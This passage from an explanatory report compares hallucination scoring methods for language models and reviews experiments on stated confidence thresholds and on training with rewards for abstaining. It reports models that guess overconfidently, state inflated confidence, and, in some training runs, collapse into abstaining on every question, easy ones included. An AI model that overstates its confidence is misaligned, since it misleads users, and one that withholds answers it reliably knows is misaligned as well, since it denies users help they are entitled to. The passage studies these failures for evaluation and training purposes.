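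The ranking of the companies has also changed. Anthropic had the lowest hallucination rates in 2025. In late 2026, its leading models answer readily, while Google's Gemini 4 models decline far more often.

The rate varies between settings of the same model. Artificial Analysis measured 11% for Carbon with high reasoning effort, and its current leaderboard lists 4% for the medium setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2% without naming the setting, and describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. This minimum accuracy keeps very small models that decline almost every question off the top of the list. At 45% accuracy or more, a rate of 4.2% means that the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

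Memorised questions probably explain little of the ranking. Across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out, the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points. Small gaps between models may still be due to luck, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists only one attempt per question. For a model with Fable's results, sampling 3,000 questions gives the net score a standard error of about 1.2 points.

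### Anthropic's net score

Anthropic uses the same net score in its reports. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. The model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, so it got 27% wrong, for a net score of about 33. The model's hallucination rate would be 68% under the *AA-Omniscience* formula.

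A model's net score can stay about the same even when the model abstains less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions asked without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

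If the two models' other answers were much the same, about half of the additional answers must have been right. With a penalty of 1, such answers add nothing to the net score on average, so it barely moved. Mythos 5.1 has the higher accuracy but is the worse model for a user who needs 75% confidence. Anthropic's summary is informative because it gives the direction of all three changes as well as the net score, and readers couldn't have worked out those changes from the net score alone.

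### How to report a comparison

The most useful results to publish are the counts of right, wrong and abstained responses on the full set of questions, with partial answers listed separately if the grader allows them. Readers can calculate every single-point score in this section from those counts, but they can't recover the counts from an F-score, a hallucination rate or a net score alone.

The counts also show which of two systems suits a given user. If the bolder system has more right answers and more wrong ones, the two systems tie at a threshold equal to its extra right answers divided by the sum of its extra right and extra wrong answers. The bolder system suits users with a lower threshold, and the more cautious system suits users with a higher one.

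| Bolder system | More cautious system | More right | More wrong | Threshold at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | Honest abstainer | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 17 | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 21 | 7 | 74% |

Fable is therefore better for someone who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and Carbon is better for someone who needs to be 90% sure. The figure in the first row is 30% because each of the guesser's extra answers has a 30% chance of being right.

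With more than two systems, it is easier to publish the penalised score at several thresholds. The table below shows the late-2026 results with penalties of 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

| | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 29 |

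Fable leads clearly at the lowest penalty and Argon at the highest. At *L* = 3, Fable and the two Gemini models are too close to rank because the published figures are rounded. Heavier penalties also make scores more subject to chance, and the standard error of Fable's score grows from about 1.2 points at *L* = 1 to about 6 at *L* = 9.

These scores apply different penalties to the same answers from each model. A user can expect similar scores if the models behave as they did on the test, but a model told about a penalty of 9 might have answered fewer questions. A negative score at *L* = 9 therefore doesn't show that Fable is unable to answer more cautiously.

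To find out which of two systems is more accurate, a tester should compare them at equal coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of the questions. If both give a confidence score with each answer, the tester can drop the least confident answers from the system that answers more until the coverage matches, then count each system's errors. The remaining answers may be to different questions, but both selections come from the same full set. If the systems were asked different sets of questions, the tester also has to adjust for difficulty.

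Without confidence scores, a tester can instead raise the cautious system's coverage by telling it to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Published counts allow a rougher check. Fable answers at least 28 percentage points more of the questions than Carbon, if partial answers count as blanks. To match Fable's accuracy at the same coverage, Carbon would have to get about 74% of its additional answers right. Its confidence would have to be far too low for it to decline questions it could get right that often, so Fable would probably still get more right at equal coverage. The same calculation for the 2024 SimpleQA results is less decisive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed to get only 27% of its additional answers right to match GPT-4o, which is quite possible given that it got 44% right on the questions it did answer.

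## Stating the scoring rule in the question and checking that the model follows it

Claude Fable 5.2 scores −29 on *AA-Omniscience* with a nine-point penalty for each error, but it was not told about that penalty before it answered. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how errors and abstentions are scored, just as students usually know the marking scheme before an exam. They call such a question an open rubric. Most benchmarks use closed rubrics, which omit the scoring rule.

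### Why no single model wins under a hidden penalty

The best way to answer a test depends on its penalty for errors. The three test-takers in the worked example know the same things, but which of them scores highest changes as the penalty rises.

| | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 67.8 | 35.6 | −28.8 | −544 |
| Honest abstainer | 55.8 | 51.6 | 43.2 | −24 |
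| Cherry-picker | 19.8 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 16 |
| Someone who knows the penalty | 67.8 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 16 |

The person in the last row knows no more about the subject than the others, but scores as well as the best of the three in every column. They do this by guessing when errors carry no penalty and answering only the questions they are surest of when the penalty is very large.

If the question doesn't state the penalty, a developer has to settle on one of the first three rows. A cautious model then looks weak on accuracy, and a bold one looks weak wherever errors are penalized. With an open rubric, the same model can guess or abstain as instructed, so caution no longer lowers its accuracy. In the SimpleQA runs, for example, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the question given to both models included an instruction to guess.

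The rubric is a short note that the tester adds after the question. For a threshold of 75%, the tester instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and states that an abstention earns 75% of the credit. For a test without a penalty, the tester instructs the model to always give its best guess. The questions and the answer key stay the same, so a tester can turn an existing benchmark into a series of tests by changing the threshold. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to writing more hallucination tests, which leaderboards rarely include.

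### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics change which system looks best. In February 2026, they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

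The table gives the average score per question on the error-penalty scale.

| | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
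| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under closed rubrics, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also reduced the share of wrong answers (the gap between the first two columns) from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. A developer who deducted a point per error would therefore adopt the check despite the lower accuracy.

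Under open rubrics, the version with the check scored higher in both columns. At *L* = 1, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

At *L* = 0 the instructions forbid abstaining, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points in accuracy there therefore comes from having a second attempt. The result still shows a system that behaves differently under different rules and scores higher under both.

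A large enough penalty for wrong answers would favour the check even if the question didn't state the penalty. Under closed rubrics, Gemini without the check has 10 points more right answers and 19 points more wrong ones, so the two versions score the same at a confidence threshold of about 34%. For the other three models, that threshold is between about 19% and 29%. At higher thresholds, the version with the check scores better. The open rubric matters because it removes the check's conflict with accuracy, the number most leaderboards show.

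Stating the rule also changed the models' scores without the check. At *L* = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. When Claude Opus 4.5 was told to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% and Grok 4's lead over it fell from 12 points to 3, so most of that lead had come from Claude's abstentions.

At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, though, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases except one, but it didn't rise enough. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at *L* = 3, and fewer than 90% at *L* = 9. The researchers call this strong overconfidence. A model could also score below zero by answering even when its own estimate of its chances is below the threshold, and the score alone can't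 distinguish this fault from overconfidence.

Each model ran with default settings and without any adjustment for cost, so the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison between companies. The article also lists GPT-5 as a tested model, while OpenAI's instructions for rerunning the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2. Neither point affects the comparison of each model with and without the check, which uses the same pair of answers in both cases.

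A more serious limitation is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model might do well on open rubrics and still guess confidently when someone simply asks it a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state thresholds and that closed rubrics are closer to everyday use. They add that a closed rubric could test whether a model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do, if scorers could agree on the harms. A company that builds a product on a model can put a threshold in the model's standing instructions, but this helps only if the model follows it.

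### How to test whether a model follows the threshold

A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers whenever its own probability of being correct is above that threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can't observe this probability directly, so Moon uses the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model behaves as compliance implies.

- Coverage must not rise as the threshold rises.
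- If the model declines a question at one threshold, it must not answer it at a higher one.
- At equal coverage, the model should choose which questions to answer at least as well as a simple ranking by confidence does.

Suppose a model declines to name a film's director when the threshold is 50%, but names one when it is 75%. To comply both times, the model would have to think its answer less than 50% likely to be right and also more than 75% likely. It therefore can't have complied both times unless the stated threshold changed its belief or its decision was partly random.

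A model can pass the checks on coverage and reversals without following the scoring rule. A model that always abstains passes both, and so does one that always answers, so the tester also has to look at which questions the model answered.

This check needs the answers the model would have given to the questions it declined. *I-CALM* gets them by asking for a best guess after every abstention. The tester then selects the questions with the lowest confidence, as many as the model declined, and counts how many correct answers each selection would lose. In the worked test, skipping the 40 least certain questions loses 12 correct answers on average, while skipping 40 at random loses about 27, both at 60% coverage. If the model's own choices do no better than the confidence ranking, the tester may as well use the ranking.

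### A line about the reply format outweighs the threshold

Moon applied these tests to 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. They come from four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training after pretraining. The short factual questions came from the datasets TriviaQA and PopQA, and the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording.

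With a stated threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

This jump alone does not show that the models had begun to follow the rule. If they had, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would have made them abstain more often. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when no scoring rule was given.

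Other wording changes also had large effects. All but one of the instructions below state a 75% threshold or a penalty that implies it.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| Three points off for an error, none for "I don't know" | 24% |
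| Reply "I don't know" if below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know; no threshold | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' wording, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Simple permission to say "I don't know" produced more abstention than any threshold stated without the "I abstain" line. That line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects. But restricting the length alone lowered abstention, so the line probably increased abstention mainly by naming a way to abstain.

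Reversals were common without the line. Across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, no fixed belief could explain the models' decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and for one checkpoint the figure was 40%. With the line, reversals nearly disappeared, because the models declined almost every question at every threshold.

At a threshold of 50%, a model that judged its chances well would have answered far more than 7% of the questions. A calibrated confidence measure taken from the same models could select 46% of the questions, on average, and the models' answers to those were right 71% of the time. The flat abstention rate would still be consistent with compliance if the models thought nearly all of their answers were less than 50% likely to be right. That isn't absurd, since the checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer.

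Another objection is that abstention had little room to rise, since it was already 93% at a threshold of 50%. Moon answers this with results from four other open models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions when given the line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

#### Giving the model its probability

A model might fail because it can't estimate its chances, or because it doesn't apply the threshold to its estimate. To separate these causes, Moon showed each checkpoint a question, its own earlier answer and a sentence stating the probability that the answer was correct. Under a stated rule, the model then had to either give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, it should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

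The measure of success is 1 for a model that switches exactly when it should and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The average was 0.037. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Some of these models can therefore partly apply the rule when given only numbers, but they hardly apply it to their own answers. The test is imperfect because Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer instead of relying only on the probability they were given.

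#### Which questions the models declined

Moon's results on which questions the models chose to abstain on are much less settled. One ranking used the probability that a model gave to "true" when asked, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct. At equal coverage, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than abstaining by this ranking would have. They withheld about 6 fewer than under a ranking by whether the model said beforehand that it knew the answer, though that difference could be due to chance.

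Both results depended on the checkpoint, on how answers that changed between prompts were handled, and on what counted as an abstention. Nearly two fifths of the abstentions under the plain rule were replies that the grading model classified as non-answers even though their first sentence didn't decline to answer. A stricter grader that counted only explicit refusals found almost none in three of the four model families. Testers who compare abstention rates should publish the rule they used to identify abstentions.

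### Other experiments with stated penalties

Moon's models are small. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including larger ones such as Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. In their framework, RiskEval, they tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, the reply "ABSTAIN" earns 0 and an error loses a stated number of points, which they vary up to 100. They also ask the model how confident it is.

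With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where most of these models got most questions wrong, they should have declined to answer nearly every question. They still answered almost all of them, and their abstention rate barely changed with the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't fall either. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

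Some of this may be due to the prompt. Both versions told the model to provide its best answer, which is in some tension with permission to abstain, and neither gave the threshold that the penalty implies. Kalai and colleagues' note includes the threshold, and their four models abstained more as it rose. However, they report that a small trial with penalties in place of credits gave similar results, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different models and questions.

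In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more as the confidence threshold in its prompt rose, and its answers became more accurate. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and a fifth for seeking help. They told the model to rate its confidence silently and answer only if it was above the threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

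GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold as stated, though. The researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options when it couldn't abstain, and fitted a formula to its decisions. According to the formula, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. At a threshold of 90%, it would be more likely to abstain than to answer even if it were completely confident. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model following the rule would have answered every question.

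GPT-4o was therefore too cautious for the stated rule, while the models in RiskEval were too bold. The direction of the error varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of that prompt, and 13 produced abstention above 80% at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention, so their figures for Gemma come from a prompt chosen because it made the model abstain.

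Kumaran and colleagues also found a direction in Gemma's internal activity that separates confident decisions from doubtful ones, and pushed the model along it while it answered. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt to 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. This is good evidence that confidence helps determine whether Gemma abstains, but it doesn't show that the confidence is well founded. Coverage nearly tripled between the two extremes, yet accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 59% to 54%, so the model was poor at picking out the questions it would get wrong.

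#### Rewarding abstention

The full prompt in *I-CALM* includes the payoffs described earlier, which set a threshold of 70%. It also includes a short list of principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and a request for a confidence score. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions when nothing encouraged it to abstain, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. By abstaining, it avoided 64% of the errors it would otherwise have made and kept 81% of the right answers.

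That is a real improvement, but under the announced payoffs GPT-5 mini would still have earned only about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by replying "I don't know" to everything. For this model, the prompt also did not beat a simple confidence ranking, which had 32% wrong answers at the same coverage. The prompt did better than the ranking for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

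In the same experiment, simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain gave results that varied widely between models. Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. The announced reward for abstaining had more effect than any other part of the prompt, yet Moon found that raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns anything and much less to how much it earns.

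Moon summarises two other studies with similar results. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions and found that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their scores. The models chose better when the researchers presented the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) also found that penalties in the prompt had only a partial effect on abstention.

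### Where larger models do better

The best evidence that scale helps comes from comparing Kalai and colleagues' frontier models with Moon's four small ones. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, the final versions of Moon's models scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, as the frontier models had on the original. But the frontier models generally abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, and none of the small models did.

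Moon's larger open models had mixed results. OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters, scored above always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did under the plain rule. But it did not follow the rule, since its abstention rate stayed roughly flat at 40%, 36% and 37% for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters each, did much better than the small models when given the probability of being right, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. When they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about three points.

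Size alone doesn't predict well whether a model will follow the stated rule. DeepSeek, the largest of the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, came closest to giving its confidence and the threshold equal weight, but other large models in RiskEval ignored the penalty. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, so whether the leading models of late 2026 follow a stated threshold is still unknown.

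### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released version of OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated rule, using 2,276 trivia questions, each with several scoring rules. At thresholds of 50% and 90%, the target response was the model's own answer if a calibrated estimate of its chance of being correct exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt stated no rule or forbade abstaining, the target was always an answer.

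The model did poorly at thresholds it hadn't seen in training, which suggests it hadn't learned what a threshold means. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient, unseen threshold of 30%. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions and did no better than always abstaining.

The model's learned caution also appeared to depend on the exact form of the prompt. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised coverage at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%.

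Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Reversals dropped from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. The model scored better than always abstaining at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training, but it still didn't at 75%. Asking for a short reply again made it go back to answering. This version also had 50% more training examples, which may explain some of the improvement, and Moon ran it only once.

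A different approach, training the model to accurately estimate its chance of being correct, failed on OLMo 3. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29% confidence in about 99% of its answers. Both kinds of training did better on Qwen2.5-7B, with positive scores at the 75% threshold. Each method was run only once on that model, so these results mainly show that the failures on OLMo 3 don't rule out training in general.

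### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model won't apply the threshold, a program can do it instead. Moon's version has four steps.

1. The model gives its best answer, with abstention forbidden.
2. In a fresh chat, the model reads the question and the answer, and the program records the probability it gives to "true".
3. The program converts this figure into a realistic chance of being right, using questions whose correct answers are known. If answers with a recorded figure of 95% are right only 70% of the time, 95% becomes 70%.
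4. The program releases the answer if the converted figure is above the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

In this design, coverage can't rise with the threshold and reversals can't happen, because the same figure is compared with a higher threshold each time. This doesn't guarantee a good score. The next table compares the design with the "I abstain" line across the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the average credit per question above what always abstaining would earn.

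| Threshold | Coverage: line | Coverage: program | Accuracy on attempted questions: line | Accuracy on attempted questions: program | Gain: line | Gain: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At 50%, the program did clearly better for all 12 checkpoints, mainly because it answered many more questions. At 75%, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. There was still room for improvement at 50%, where releasing every correct answer and withholding the rest would have gained 0.237.

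Wang and colleagues tried a simpler version that applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence without converting it first. These are their results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and divided by 1 + *L* to put them on a common scale.

| | Model decides | Program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
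| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.85 | −0.17 |

The program raised the score for all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that was missing from their decisions. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for a blank test. The models overstated their chances of being right so much that many wrong answers passed even a very high threshold. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, stated an average confidence of 89%, with an average calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

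The conversion step is meant to fix this, but it is also the method's weak point. When Moon worked out the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored below both always abstaining and the "I abstain" line. A figure that meant a 75% chance of being right on trivia questions probably meant a lower chance on obscure ones. When the conversion was worked out on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which did less damage. It beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold and roughly matched it at 75%.

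The labelled questions therefore need to resemble those the system will receive, but there don't have to be very many. With OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining, 200 were enough, and 2,540 added little more. An external threshold also requires an extra call to the model for each answer. Moon notes that models Mohamadi and colleagues had trained for a specific penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

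## Training language models with credit for abstaining

A developer who controls a model's training can build the penalty for errors into the training instead of applying a threshold afterwards. A reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for an error sets the same threshold *t* as in an exam. But training changes the model in small steps after each batch of sampled replies, not by calculating expected rewards, and those steps don't always lead to the best policy.

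### How the reward changes the model

Most of the experiments below use GRPO or a close variant. The model gives several replies to the same question, and a program compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight replies, two of which are abstentions. The table shows each reply's reward minus the group average.

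| Reward | The six answers | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 2 right, 4 wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 or −1 | 2 right, 4 wrong | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1, 0 or −1 | 4 right, 2 wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The two-valued reward discourages abstentions as much as errors. The three-valued reward encourages abstaining in the second row, where a third of the answers were right, and discourages it in the third row, where two thirds were right. In general, an abstention scores above the group average exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right is below *t*.

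In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with each kind of reward, using a penalty of 1. The results are averages over four question-answering benchmarks, which the models answered without consulting documents.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
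| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

For Llama, the three-valued reward reduced right answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points, so the two versions tie at a confidence threshold of about 12%. For Qwen, they tie at about 15%. The three-valued version is better for anyone who requires more confidence than that.

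The three-valued reward also did better than training the models on examples of abstention. In that method, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, taught the model to reply "I don't know". Qwen trained this way got 11.3% wrong, slightly fewer than with the reward, but only 9.8% right.

The weakest results came from MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks. Llama's accuracy on it was 8.2% with the three-valued reward and 16.4% with the two-valued one. Even with documents to consult, both models scored slightly below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

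### Training at a range of penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties on wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and declined to answer 19.5%, mostly the harder puzzles.

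They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics and tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last column compares each model with the one above it and estimates how many of the extra abstentions replaced right answers.

| *L* | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right answers among those newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
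| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 88% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removed nearly half the errors and lost almost no correct answers. Raising it to 2 was not worthwhile, because the model withheld answers that were right about 90% of the time, when a 67% chance of being right was enough to justify answering. The model trained with a penalty of 1 scored slightly higher under a penalty of 2 than the model trained with that penalty. At a penalty of 10, withholding answers that are right 88% of the time is just worthwhile.

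These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. The grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their notation. These answers made up between 10% and 21% of each model's errors, and a heavy penalty for errors applies equally to them and to real mistakes.

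High penalties can also suppress answers that a model could give reliably. On one logic puzzle, which Mohamadi and colleagues picked as an extreme case, the model trained without a penalty was right on every attempt, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of attempts. An answer that is always right exceeds any confidence threshold, so withholding it lowers the score at every penalty, though the researchers regard such caution as part of the trade-off.

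A developer can recover some of the lost answers by using the models in sequence, starting with the one that abstains most often and passing each unanswered question to one that abstains less. On the mathematics problems, this sequence got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 model calls per question. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many calls as the full sequence.

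*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* instead keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to 0.3. By the break-even formula, those rewards set thresholds from 2.5% to 65%, which cover only the lower part of Mohamadi and colleagues' range. The study also found that this setting controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

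### Collapse into constant abstention

When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty to 20 on the logic puzzles, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle, which scores zero, even though a better policy was available. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored about 0.56 points per puzzle under a penalty of 20.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can miss a better policy. In the worked test, with a penalty of 3, answering all 100 questions loses 28.8 points on average, and answering none loses nothing. The best policy is to decline only the 40 hard questions. But the same parameters control a model's replies to every question, so a training step that makes it decline hard questions can also make it decline easy ones.

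Once the model has almost stopped answering, it recovers very slowly. If *a* is its probability of answering, the training signal on that decision is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this term shrinks by the same factor.

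They tested the account on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia on which answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

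A developer who watches only the average reward can miss the collapse, because the average rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. Plotting coverage separately for easy and hard questions would reveal the collapse.

It is less clear how often this collapse into abstaining happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues deliberately built a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and the model had to choose between answering and declining in its first word. *KARL* (2026) also reports an early and irreversible collapse, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group pushes the model towards abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues used the same rewards without a collapse, and *TIAR* (2026), another method, also avoided it. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions for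 both methods may have been easy enough for answering everything to gain points, but they did not check.

#### When the method erases the penalty

Standard GRPO can undo the developer's choice of penalty because, after subtracting the group average, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and the eighth is wrong. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. If the eighth reply were right instead, its adjusted reward would be +2.65.

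When answers are rare, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1, regardless of the penalty the developer set. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 82%, but training encourages it to answer whenever that chance is above 50%. The fault isn't visible with a penalty of 1, because the intended threshold is then 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that leaves out the division.

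#### Adjusting the reward during training

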